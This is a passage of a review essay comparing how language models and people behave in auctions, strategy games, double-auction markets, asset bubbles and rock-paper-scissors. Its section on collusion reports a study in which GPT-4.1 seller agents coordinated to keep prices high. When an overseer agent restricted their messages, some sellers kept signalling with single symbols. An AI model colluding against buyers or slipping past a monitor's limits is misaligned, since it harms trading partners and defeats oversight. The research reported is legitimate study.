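or $12 with four bidders and $15 with seven. A sensible bidder therefore bids as if its estimate were the highest, and corrects more when there are more rivals.

GPT-4o didn't correct enough. In Shah and colleagues' first-price auctions, the winner lost an average of $2.54 with four bidders and $5.55 with seven, and the share of winners who made a profit fell from 24 percent to zero. In second-price auctions, winners gained $1.30 with four bidders and lost $2.83 with seven. People also lose more as the number of bidders grows. In an experiment by Kagel and Levin (1986), their losses rose from about $1.68 with four bidders to $3.68 with seven, but the two studies' designs differ too much to compare the dollar amounts.

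All five models did worse in first-price than in second-price common-value auctions, as people do. Models can produce this ranking with little understanding, because the same overoptimistic bid costs the winner more when the winner pays what it bid. GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly when it knew its own value, but here it had errors of 30 percent in first-price auctions and 15 percent in second-price ones. It is the only reasoning model in the comparison, and none of the five dates from 2026, so the newest models may have overcome the problem.

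It remains unclear whether people would bid differently against models. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* puts language models into common-value auctions with software that simulates human bidders.

### Splitting a force over nine states

A bidder with a private value can work out what to bid in a second-price auction without considering its rivals, but a player's best allocation in the Colonel Blotto game depends on the opponent's. Two players each divide a fixed force over several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran three tournaments of a version in which two presidential candidates each divide up to 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who wins more states gets one point for the match, and each gets half a point for a tie.

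Three allocations show why there is no best one.

| Allocation | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | 12 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Five strong states | 4 | 13 | 3 | 17 | 21 | 3 | 21 | 5 | 13 |
| Counter | 5 | 14 | 4 | 18 | 22 | 4 | 22 | 6 | 5 |

The allocation with five strong states beats the nearly even one by five states to four. A counter to the five-state allocation gives up state I and sends one more trip than that allocation does to each of the other states, so it wins eight states to one. But against the nearly even allocation, the same counter wins only states B, D, E and G, and loses the match. Any fixed allocation has a counter like this, so a player has to guess what most opponents will do.

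A person submitted the second allocation. It won the first tournament, which had only human entries, and the second, which added one entry from each of a range of models. It came fourth in the third, which had 207 human entries and 207 model entries. Every entry played every other entry once. People took all of the top ten places in both mixed tournaments.

The organisers recruited human volunteers through YouTube and social media. Their median age was 23, and about 80 percent were men. The prizes were popular science books and a lunch with one of the researchers. The models were 26 systems from 2025 or earlier, from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to a Llama model with one billion parameters. The plan was to have about eight entries from each model, but many entries broke the rules, and randomly chosen models supplied the replacements.

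Across all entries in the third tournament, not just the top ten, the average person scored about 238 points and the average model entry about 175. The tournament had 85,491 matches, worth one point each. The published model scores add up to about 36,300 points, and the rest went to people.

| Entrant in the third tournament | Average points | Share of possible points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 294 | 71% |
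| Grok 4 | 291 | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 277 | 67% |
| o3 | 268 | 65% |
| Average person | 238 | 58% |
| Qwen3 Max | 238 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 178 | 43% |
| Average model entry | 175 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 16% |

Four models did clearly better than the average person, but none of their entries matched the best people, who scored between 340 and 357. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that humans outperform language models. This is true of the groups as a whole, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how many small and old models the organisers included.

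People and models also divided their trips differently. In the third tournament, 48.3 percent of human entries sent more than 11 trips to exactly five states, compared with 18.8 percent of model entries. Among people, this pattern earned about 44 points more than the baseline of just one state above 11, a category that includes the nearly even split. Dagaev and colleagues treat the number of states above 11, or strong states, as a sign of how many steps ahead a player has thought, an idea known as level-k reasoning. Thinking more steps ahead did not always help, since entries with four or fewer strong states did no better than the baseline.

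Entries with seven or eight strong states won more states per match than entries with five, but people who used seven or eight earned no more points than the baseline. Putting 12 trips into each of eight states beats an even split by a wide margin, but winning eight states to one counts no more than winning five to four. The same allocation loses narrowly to an opponent who puts 13 or more trips into each of five states, and focusing on five states was the most popular choice among people.

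Many models stayed close to an even split. In the third tournament, 27.1 percent of their entries had only one state above 11 trips, compared with 6.8 percent of human entries. The published categories cover 72.5 percent of model entries. If the table is complete, the other 27.5 percent sent no more than 11 trips to any state and so left at least one trip unused. By the published averages, these entries won about 3.8 states per match, while the remaining model entries won about 4.57 and people won 4.63. Wasted trips would then explain most of the gap between models and people in states won, but not why no model reached the top ten.

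The models also favoured certain last digits. In the third tournament, 84.8 percent of their allocations to individual states ended in 0, 1 or 2, and 42.9 percent ended in 1. Among people's allocations, 18.5 percent ended in 1. An opponent who predicts the models' allocations can easily beat them by assigning one more trip to each state.

The answer format probably hurt models that did not reason before answering, because they had to give their nine numbers before explaining them. The top four models all reason first, but two Qwen models marketed as thinking models finished tenth and twenty-first out of 26, so reasoning alone wasn't enough to finish near the top. People could spend days on their entries, and those who chose to enter a strategy tournament are probably better at such games than most people.

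People hardly changed their allocations when models joined. Dagaev and colleagues infer that people based their choices more on the rules than on who they were playing. Their success against the models therefore did not come from spotting the models' habits.

### Paying for a share of a network

In Blotto, whatever one player gains the other loses. Rivals for a limited resource can also damage each other without anyone gaining, simply by paying too much for their shares. Yao and colleagues studied this with agents that ran on Google's Gemini Pro. A network operator divides its capacity in proportion to the agents' bids, and every agent pays what it bid. If the whole capacity is worth 2 to each of two agents, who bid x and y, the first agent's payoff is

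2x / (x + y) − x

At the Nash equilibrium, both agents bid 0.5. Each receives half of the capacity, a share worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying its bid. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half but keeps 0.9. Each then has a strong incentive to bid more, because an agent whose rival bids 0.1 can keep about 1.21 by bidding 0.35.

The agents' behavior depended on the prompt. When told to consider only the current round, they settled at the Nash equilibrium. When asked for the highest total over several rounds, they changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. They cooperated reliably under a third prompt, which included an explanation that everyone gains if all lower their bids by the same factor, and advice to signal with a low bid, match a rival's low bids and punish exploitation. Under this prompt, pairs of agents came close to the highest joint payoff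 in three trials of ten rounds.

Yao and colleagues describe this as a tendency to cooperate when agents have the opportunity. But the third prompt gave the agents both the goal and the strategy, so the result mainly shows that Gemini can carry out a cooperative plan. The second prompt, which better tests what agents do on their own, did not reliably lead to cooperation.

The same study includes a Cournot game in which each of two agents earns its output times (15 − total output). At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25, but each would earn about 28.1 if both produced 3.75. The agents started at 5. One dropped to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75.

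The researchers then tested whether the agent would punish a deviation. They made the rival produce 5.625, its most profitable reply to 3.75, and the agent raised its own output to 5. When they cut the rival's output to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75. The deviation raises the rival's profit by about 3.5 in one round. If the rival then returned to 3.75 while the agent produced 5 for one round, the rival would lose about 4.7. This punishment is large enough to deter a rival that expects it, unlike the mild price reactions in Fish and colleagues' market. The agent may have punished the rival because its prompt, like the one for the network game, advised it to.

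Yao and colleagues explain the cooperation by fairness, which they found in the agents' reasoning traces. In their model, an agent maximises its own payoff plus a weight θ times its rival's, minus a penalty for producing a different amount. Leaving the penalty aside, the weight can be read off from the outputs:

θ = (15 − 2 × own output − rival's output) / rival's output

The implied weight that the first agent placed on its rival's payoff, relative to its own, was 0.4 when it cut its output to 4 units while its rival produced 5. The weight was 1 when both produced 3.75 units, as if each agent cared about its rival's payoff as much as its own.

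But a selfish agent that expects to meet its rival again could make the same choices. The last round distinguishes the two explanations, because only a fair-minded agent has a reason to hold back then. The agent produced 4.5 in round nine and 5.25 in the last round. Yao and colleagues identify 5.25 as the selfish best reply, so the result fits self-interest better than fairness. Cooperation also broke down abruptly when the agents' valuations differed a lot, and it failed in larger groups that saw only the total of everyone's actions. No people played either game.

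### A stock that runs down

The network's full capacity returns every round, however hard the agents compete for it, but agents that take too many fish from a lake now have fewer to compete for later. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim around this problem. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents fish and talk to each other, and then the remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit.

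If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the group can keep fishing indefinitely. If one agent takes 20 a month instead, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, which is less than the agents want to catch. If they divide what is left in proportion to their usual catches, the greedy agent ends up with about 53 tons in total. It would have caught 120 tons over a year by taking 10 a month. Overfishing is therefore a poor strategy even for a selfish agent, unless it expects the others to overfish anyway or the game is about to end.

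Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the stock, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54 percent of runs. They failed largely because they didn't work out how present catches would affect future ones, and they did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Those models are now several generations old. A model that calculates better should avoid the accidental collapses, but its calculations should also show that it loses nothing by taking everything in the final month.

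Communication helped the agents, as it helps people. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner found that people overused a shared resource when they could not talk, and that repeated communication brought them much closer to the best joint result. The resource recovered fully between rounds, so these subjects never had to make the calculation that many of the models failed at.

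### Contests in which the losers pay

Companies that lobby for a contract or race for a patent don't get their spending back if they lose, unlike losing bidders in an ordinary auction. Economists study this with two games in which all players pay, whether they win or lose. In a Tullock contest, as *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) explains, each player's chance of winning is usually its share of total spending. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins.

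Two players in a Tullock contest for $100 each spend $25 at the Nash equilibrium. Each wins half the time and gains $25 on average. If both spend $50, their average gain is zero. Spending more than $25 is never worthwhile, whatever the opponent bids. *Search Contests* (2026) cites a proof that total spending at equilibrium equals the value of the prize, on average, in an all-pay auction between equally placed bidders who know what the prize is worth to each other.

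People usually spend more than the equilibrium amount in both games, sometimes so much that they lose money on average. In an analysis of many such experiments, Marini and Chowdhury (2023) found that people overspend more when they play once than when they play repeatedly.

No study published by early October 2026 seems to have compared language models with people in either game. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) reviewed 15 comparisons in other strategic games and found none on contests. Teo expects models to play close to the standard solution in well-known games. Contests would be a good place to test this because people stray so far from that solution in them.

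Yao and colleagues' network game gives a hint of how agents might bid in a Tullock contest, because its payoff formula is the same as the expected payoff in such a contest for a prize of 2. The Gemini agents that considered only the current round settled on spending a quarter of the prize each, which is the equilibrium amount. People would probably have spent more. But the agents reached that amount over repeated play, and they received a guaranteed share of a resource rather than a chance to win it all. The wish to win may be part of why people overspend in Tullock contests.

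## Trading in markets with many buyers and sellers

On most stock and commodity exchanges, buyers compete with other buyers and sellers compete with other sellers. Economists call this a double auction. At any moment, a trader can announce a bid (a price they would buy at) or an ask (a price they would sell at). Everyone sees the highest bid and the lowest ask so far, and a trade happens when someone accepts one of them.

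### A market that finds its own price

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) studied whether a market with many buyers and sellers would reach the price at which supply equals demand when no trader knew that price. In his first test, each of 11 buyers received a card showing the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each of 11 sellers received a card showing the least they could accept. These limits, called reservation prices, ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents on both sides. Nobody saw anyone else's card.

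At a price of $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so the competitive equilibrium is six trades at $2.00. At $2.50, eight sellers would be willing to sell but only four buyers would be willing to buy, so a seller who couldn't find a buyer would have a reason to ask for less.

Each trade creates a gain equal to the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's, and the price determines how the two of them share it. The total gain, or surplus, is largest when the six highest buyers trade with the six lowest sellers:

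(3.25 + 3.00 + 2.75 + 2.50 + 2.25 + 2.00) − (0.75 + 1.00 + 1.25 + 1.50 + 1.75 + 2.00) = $7.50

The last buyer and seller both have a reservation price of $2.00, so their trade adds no surplus. Five trades between the right people are enough to obtain the largest possible surplus, and extra trades can even reduce the total. Smith pointed out that all 11 buyers could trade if each dealt with the seller who had the same reservation price. Each pair would have to trade at exactly that price, so the 11 trades would produce no surplus. Efficiency, the share of the largest possible surplus that the traders obtain, would be zero.

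Smith's subjects called out offers over five periods, with the same reservation prices each time. They made five trades at an average of $1.80 in the first period and six at an average of $2.03 in the fifth. Smith's records show that nobody who should have been priced out at $2.00 traded in the fifth period, so the six trades must have produced the full $7.50 in possible gains.

He also measured how widely prices were scattered:

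dispersion = 100 × (standard deviation of prices around $2.00) / $2.00

This fell from 11.8 to 3.5, which means that the typical distance from $2.00 shrank from about 24 cents to 7.

### Language models in the same market

Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, repeated this test with GPT-4 as all 22 traders. They found that prices moved around $2.00 without settling, and concluded that language models could not reach equilibrium. Their evidence for this is thin, because they report only one session, and its average price in the fifth period was $2.02, as close as Smith's subjects came. Their dispersion figures also match the gap in cents between the average price and $2.00 to within one cent in every period, so these figures seem to measure something different from Smith's.

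Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, returned to the question with newer models and ran each market ten times. All the traders in a market used the same model: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. At each turn, the software randomly picks a trader who has not yet traded in that round. The trader sees its own reservation price, the best standing bid and ask, and the history of offers, and may announce a price. A buyer that bids at least the standing ask trades immediately at that ask. A bid that only beats the standing bid replaces it, and a lower bid has no effect. The rules for sellers mirror these. A round lasts up to 300 turns, or about 14 per trader if nobody trades.

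| Traders | Trades, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7 | 28.1 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6 | 11.7 | 91% |
| Smith's subjects | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8 | 3.5 | 100% |

None of the models fully converged. GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest, came closest and was the only one whose price dispersion trended clearly downward. But after five rounds, its prices were still about as scattered as people's had been in their first period. Gemini's efficiency fell from 83 percent in the first round to 58 percent in the fourth, then partly recovered.

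The bottom row describes one group of people in one session, while the other rows are averages over ten runs. A single lucky group could make people look better at trading than they are, but Smith's other tests suggest that this group was not unusual. In six tests with different reservation prices, final dispersion before any change in supply or demand ranged from 0.6 to 9.4. All six are below GPT-5.4 mini's 11.7, although the markets differ too much for a precise comparison.

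### One cent at a time

Struski and colleagues attribute the poor results to how the models made offers, most of which improved on the standing offer by a single cent. Such a small improvement keeps nearly all of a trader's possible profit but uses up a turn. If the best bid is $1.40 and the best ask is $2.60, traders who close the gap a cent at a time need 120 turns, or 40 percent of the round, to complete one trade. A buyer with a reservation price of $3.25 could instead accept the ask at once and earn 65 cents.

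GPT-5.4 traders mostly refused to do this until the gap had almost closed, and averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round. Unless the number of trades varied a great deal between runs, some of the surplus was lost because the wrong traders traded, and not just because there were too few trades. Three trades between the right traders produce 80 percent of the maximum surplus and four produce 93 percent, but GPT-5.4 obtained 67 percent in the last round with an average of 3.5 trades.

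The explanation fits Gemini less well. Its traders accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents on average, yet their markets had the most scattered prices in the last round. A trader who accepts early trades at whatever price is on offer, which may be far from $2.00. Greater willingness to accept offers therefore doesn't always make a market work better.

GPT-5.4 mini fell between the other two, mainly because its buyers and sellers behaved differently. More than 90 percent of its sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, while nearly 40 percent of its buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents. The reservation prices on the two sides mirror each other, so the market's design gave neither side an advantage. The buyers' concessions probably explain why the average price was above $2.00 in every round. They reduced efficiency only slightly, because total surplus depends on who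 trades and not on how traders split the gain.

Trying to earn more doesn't fully explain GPT-5.4's behaviour either. Once a trader on one side had opened the market, traders on the other side almost always made their first offer at their reservation price, which would leave them no profit if anyone accepted it. A trader that wanted only to earn more would start with a price more favourable to itself and concede later if necessary.

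Gemini was the only model whose reasoning Struski and colleagues could read. Its traders used more words about strategy and maximising profit when they made small improvements, and more words about urgency and securing a trade when they accepted an offer. This is consistent with traders first trying to earn more and later worrying about missing out, but the written reasoning may not show what caused their decisions.

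Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer round might have allowed more trades, but they argue that slowness is itself a failing, because a market wastes possible gains until it reaches equilibrium. That argument is sound where delay is costly, as on a real exchange, but it is less convincing when the models are compared with Smith's subjects, whose periods continued until offers stopped leading to trades, up to a limit of five to ten minutes. The models' instructions mentioned a cap on orders but not its size, so a model might reasonably have traded as if it had more turns than it did. Running the same markets with 3,000 turns would show whether the models were slow or would never have converged.

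The instructions may also have made the models less willing to compromise than the people. Smith told buyers to be entirely willing to pay their full reservation price rather than go without. Struski and colleagues told model buyers to buy at the lowest possible price and maximise profit, but did not tell them how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading. Money cannot explain the difference, because Smith's subjects, like the models, traded for imaginary profits. Smith introduced cash payments only in later experiments.

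A double auction can move towards the competitive equilibrium without skilful bargaining. Earlier simulations showed this with programs that made random offers but were barred from trading at a loss. Random offers often jump across the gap between the best bid and ask. GPT-5.4's one-cent steps rarely did, which may be why more capable traders could produce a worse market. Struski and colleagues caution that three models are too few to show that small models trade better in general.

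### When high prices look like collusion

A high price in a double auction could also come from sellers working together. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers and five buyers traded units of metal for 30 rounds. Each unit cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Each trader could trade one unit per round, at a price halfway between the matched bid and ask. GPT-4.1 played every trader in the basic version. Sellers could send each other one message per round in ten sessions and could not message each other in another ten.

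Sellers who could send messages asked for higher prices, and their asks became more alike over time. A second model, which read the sellers' reasoning but not their messages, also found more signs of coordination. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. Agrawal and colleagues take $90 as the competitive price and treat higher prices, combined with coordination, as evidence of collusion.

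Struski and colleagues object that this inference assumes honest traders would reach the competitive price, which their own traders did not do. The GPT-5.4 mini sellers could not message each other, yet average prices stayed above equilibrium throughout. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that a seller might cut its ask by one cent in a quiet market to show that it wants to cooperate. In Struski and colleagues' markets, however, sellers usually undercut each other by one cent.

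Another problem is that any price between $80 and $100 is competitive in this market, not just $90. At any of these prices, all five sellers want to sell and all five buyers want to buy, so supply equals demand. A price of $90 splits the gain equally. At $96, buyers would get less of the gain, but the price alone would not show that sellers had held back supply.

Lost trades are better evidence that sellers asked for too much. Sellers' total profit averaged $451 with messages and $613 without. Dividing these totals by the average profit per lot implies roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers who could talk apparently asked for prices that buyers often refused. They may have lost money as a result, though Agrawal and colleagues' 95 percent confidence intervals for the two profits overlap.

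Some of the evidence holds despite this objection. The same model played the versions with and without messages, so the messages' effect can be measured without knowing the competitive price. The effect is clearer in asking prices than in trade prices, where the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap. What sellers wrote is also evidence, because an agreement to keep prices up is collusion whether or not it works. In one variation, an overseer agent could limit sellers to five characters per message after it detected collusion, and some sellers kept sending single symbols, such as a downward arrow. When a simulated chief executive pressed sellers to keep margins high, the average trade price was about $96, a much larger change than the messages produced.

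### Shares that traders can resell

Smith's buyers kept what they bought. Traders who can resell an asset may pay more than it is worth because they expect to sell it for even more later. When enough traders do this, the price can rise far above the asset's value and then crash. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would form such bubbles in an experiment where human traders often do.

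Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash, then trades for 30 periods. Each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5 percent interest. After the last period, each share turns into 14 units of cash. The average dividend is 0.7, which is 5 percent of 14, so a share bought for 14 earns as much on average as 14 units of cash. Economists call this price the fundamental value. At a price of 28, the average dividend is 2.5 percent of the price, so buying makes sense only for someone who expects to resell the share at a profit.

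Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six language models. Each model market used 20 copies of the same model. The average price in the human markets typically differed from the fundamental value by about 21 units (root mean squared error). The error was about 5 units for GPT-3.5, the worst of the models, and less than 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

The models still differed in how their prices moved. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash, while GPT-3.5's prices rose steadily and never crashed. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before correcting, further below than any human market that Henning and colleagues observed. When Henning and colleagues put four copies of each model in one market, prices stayed near 14 in two runs and formed a bubble in the third, which peaked lower than the average human market.

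The models' prompt included the redemption price of 14 and a warning about paying more than that near the end. People received similar information, but they learned the rules from a video at the start and then had 20 seconds to place each order, while the models received the full text every period. Giving people the written rules and more time would show whether these differences helped the models. All six models are also several generations old.

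### Forecasts that move the price

In another group of experiments, people or models forecast a price, and a formula turns their forecasts into the actual price. Forecasters are paid for accuracy, so one can do well without taking anything from the others. This makes the experiments less directly competitive than trading, but they isolate the expectations that drive a bubble.

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, used two such markets from a 2009 experiment with people. Six forecasters predict the price for 50 periods. Apart from a little random noise, the rules are:

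speculative market: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)

farm market: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

In the speculative market, as in a stock market, people who expect a high price buy and push it up. In the farm market, farmers who expect a high price grow more, and the extra supply brings it down. In both, if everyone predicts 60, the price is 60. But if everyone predicts 70, the price is about 69.5 in the speculative market and 50.5 in the farm market, so the mistake is obvious at once only in the farm market.

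In the farm market, people usually brought the price to 60 within about ten periods, while GPT-4 took 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 about 25. In the speculative market, the price often kept fluctuating around 60 when people traded. With GPT-4 it quickly settled slightly above 60, as it did in one of the human groups shown for comparison, and with GPT-3.5 it went through large, slow swings. Both models, like the people, followed price trends in the speculative market and mostly ignored them in the farm market.

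These results depended on how many of their own earlier responses the models could see. All versions saw the full price history, but GPT-4 did not settle in either market when it could see only one earlier response, and did when it could see three or more. The models' forecasting methods also varied less than people's. In the speculative market, for example, some people added the trend to the last price, while others adjusted their earlier forecasts more gradually. The models did not divide into such groups.

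A bubble may end with little deliberation by the agents. In one GPT-3.5 market, as prices levelled off, an agent wrote that it expected a further rise but lowered its forecast by 2.5. The price stopped rising, and the other agents eventually lowered their forecasts too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the first agent's lower forecast to randomness in the model's output.

### Which models form bubbles

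*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a market where human groups had produced much larger bubbles. The price rule is the same as in the speculative market above, without the noise, and the fundamental value is again 60. But here forecasters must predict the next price before they learn the current one. They can forecast up to 1,000, and learn of this limit only if they try to exceed it. Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300 for at least three periods.

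The table shows the human groups and seven of the models. The peak prices follow from the published figures for the largest overpricing.

| Forecasters | Markets | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMO3-7B-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
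| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | – | – |

Language models can therefore produce bubbles as large as people's, contrary to what Henning and colleagues' results might suggest. But ten of the 15 models never produced a bubble. Three of those ten, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash, stayed at or very close to 60. Most agents running the other seven still made systematically biased forecasts. Human bubbles built up slowly and collapsed fast, while Qwen3-14B's rose in less than half the time and took longer to fall.

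Saxena and colleagues suggest that, to form a bubble, a model needs enough ability to extend an accelerating trend but not enough to work out the fundamental value, and must also tend to make extreme forecasts. One test supports the lower limit on ability, since Qwen3-14B formed bubbles when it reasoned before answering but not when the researchers turned reasoning off. The upper limit is harder to judge because the models that stayed near 60 differ from Qwen3-14B in training as well as ability. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash also identified the original experiment when shown its instructions, although none of the models could state how high the human bubble had risen.

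### The variety of traders

Every model except Qwen3-32B formed a bubble in either all of its markets or none of them. Saxena and colleagues then gave each of the six forecasters a different model. Only Qwen3-14B and OLMO3-7B-Think had formed bubbles when every forecaster used the same model, but bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs of the mixed market. Some bubbles formed only after a calm first half, so early stability did not reliably predict whether a bubble would form.

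The models that had predicted 60 in their own markets did not keep doing so. If five forecasters keep predicting 80 and one keeps predicting 60, the price is about 75.9. Under the experiment's payment rule, each of the five then earns about 848 of a possible 1,300 points per period, while the one predicting 60, the fundamental value, earns nothing. A forecaster therefore earns more by predicting what the others predict, even if it has correctly worked out that the asset is overpriced.

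When Saxena and colleagues put one GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, that agent abandoned 60 and followed the trend. Compared with a market of six Qwen agents, Gemini made the average bubble shorter and sharper, while GPT-5 Mini made it build more slowly and fall slightly more slowly. A model that keeps prices stable among its own copies may therefore not do so in a market with other models.

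Filling a market with copies of one model probably accounts for part of the lower variety among model traders, so mixed groups are a fairer comparison with human ones. Bubbles formed in five of six human groups and in 52 percent of the mixed market's runs. Six groups are too few to show that people are more prone to bubbles than this mixture of models. If the true rate for people were also 52 percent, five or more of the six groups would still form bubbles about 13 percent of the time.

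## Predicting what a rival will do

In the forecasting markets that formed bubbles, even an agent that knew what the asset was worth earned more by predicting the other forecasters' predictions. To do this, a player needs an opponent model, which is a representation of how its rival chooses that it can use to predict the rival's next move. Markets are a poor place to study opponent models because a good price depends on costs and demand as well as on the rival. Simple games remove costs and demand, so a player's success depends only on what the other players do.

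### Finding the pattern in rock-paper-scissors

The Nash equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, giving each move a one-third chance. A player who does this wins a third of the rounds and loses a third on average, whatever the rival does. To win more often than they lose, a player has to find a pattern in the rival's moves.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares how well people and four language models predict a rival's moves. The human results come from a 2024 experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people played against 15 simple programs, or bots. Each game lasted 300 rounds, and a player scored 3 points for winning a round, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Each model played 20 games against each of the same bots.

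Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule in 90 percent of rounds. One cycled from rock to paper to scissors, another copied the player's last move, and two chose their next move according to whether they had just won, lost or tied. The other eight adapted to the player by looking for patterns in the player's moves and playing whatever would beat the move they predicted.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against both fixed-rule and adaptive bots. Against the fixed-rule bots, the models reached a nearly optimal win rate much sooner, although people eventually reached a similar one. The gap was especially large against the two bots that reacted to the last result, where people did little better than chance over the whole game. Neither the models nor people did much better than chance against the most complex fixed rule. Against the two hardest adaptive bots,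 the models won slightly more than a third of the rounds, while people won less than a third, which is worse than playing at random.

The fourth model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B, won less often as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it could not use a long record of moves. They cite a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues that tested older models on a ten-round version of the game. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, and GPT-4 found basic patterns but did worse than people.

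The models had one advantage over people in this comparison, because their prompt listed all the earlier rounds before every move. People saw the result of each round and a tally of their progress, and had to remember the rest. This difference could account for much of the models' speed, though GPT OSS received the same list and did badly. Showing people the full list would help measure how much of the gap is due to memory. People had an advantage too, because the experimenters told them that the bots' strategies were fixed, which the models' prompt did not mention.

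### Two ways of keeping count

Suppose a rival usually moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, but breaks the rule one time in ten. After 60 moves, a player could have counted the following:

| Rival's previous move | Then rock | Then paper | Then scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Scissors | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A player who keeps only the totals sees no pattern and wins a third of the rounds, averaging 0.67 points per round. A player who keeps the whole table knows that paper usually follows rock, so they play scissors after the rival plays rock. This player wins 90 percent of the rounds and averages 2.65 points.

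To find out which kind of count people and models seemed to use, Wang and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and repeatedly revises short programs. Each program predicted the player's next move from the moves and points so far, and the system favoured programs that were accurate and simple. For people and for each model, Wang and colleagues then picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

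The programs for people and for GPT OSS counted only how often the rival made each move, as in the bottom row of the table. Those for the two Gemini models counted how often each move followed each other move, as in the full table. The program for GPT-5.1 used the previous two moves, which requires 27 counts instead of nine. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models win more often because they keep more complex models of their opponents.

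This explanation does not fully account for the bots that people struggled with most relative to the models. Two of those bots chose each move based on the last result. Even the larger opponent tables record only the rival's moves, not who won, so a larger table of this kind would not by itself reveal the rule.

But each program also had a second table, which estimated how many points each of the player's own moves was worth. In the programs for people, Gemini and GPT-5.1, these estimates depended on what both players had done in the previous round, which is enough to work out who won it. This table also explains how people could beat a bot that cycled through the moves, even though its totals showed no pattern.

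The human program updated this second table only for the move the player had made. The programs for Gemini and GPT-5.1 also updated it for the two moves the player had not made, using what those moves would have earned. Updating the table for all three moves each round may explain the models' faster learning at least as well as the larger opponent tables do.

Wang and colleagues caution that a program can predict a player's moves without describing what caused them. The predictions are also far from perfect. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash typically assigned a probability of 0.49 to the move the model made, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Because a single program had to fit all the people, it describes an average player. If only some people remembered sequences, the best program for the group could be simpler than the best one for many of its members.

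The evidence that people and models played differently is stronger than the evidence about why. The program for people predicted each model's moves less well than that model's own program did, even after Wang and colleagues refitted its settings to the model. But the programs for Gemini and GPT-5.1 were almost interchangeable.

None of the programs allowed for a rival that was also trying to predict the player. This makes every player in the study, human or model, a level-1 player, meaning one who predicts the rival but assumes the rival isn't predicting them. Level 1 is enough against a rival that follows a fixed rule, but a player could do better against an adaptive bot by also considering what the bot expects. If the bot has learned that the player often repeats rock, it will play paper, so the player should switch to scissors.

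The fixed bots also never changed their rules, so playing against them did not test how a player adapts when an old pattern stops working. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found that models playing rock-paper-scissors used human rules of thumb, such as changing strategy in response to the last result. But the models applied these rules more rigidly than people and responded less to changes in the game. Even reasoning models sometimes struggled to find a good strategy when they had to adapt. So even if a model finds a fixed pattern faster than a person does, it may be slower to give it up.

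### Guessing two thirds of the average

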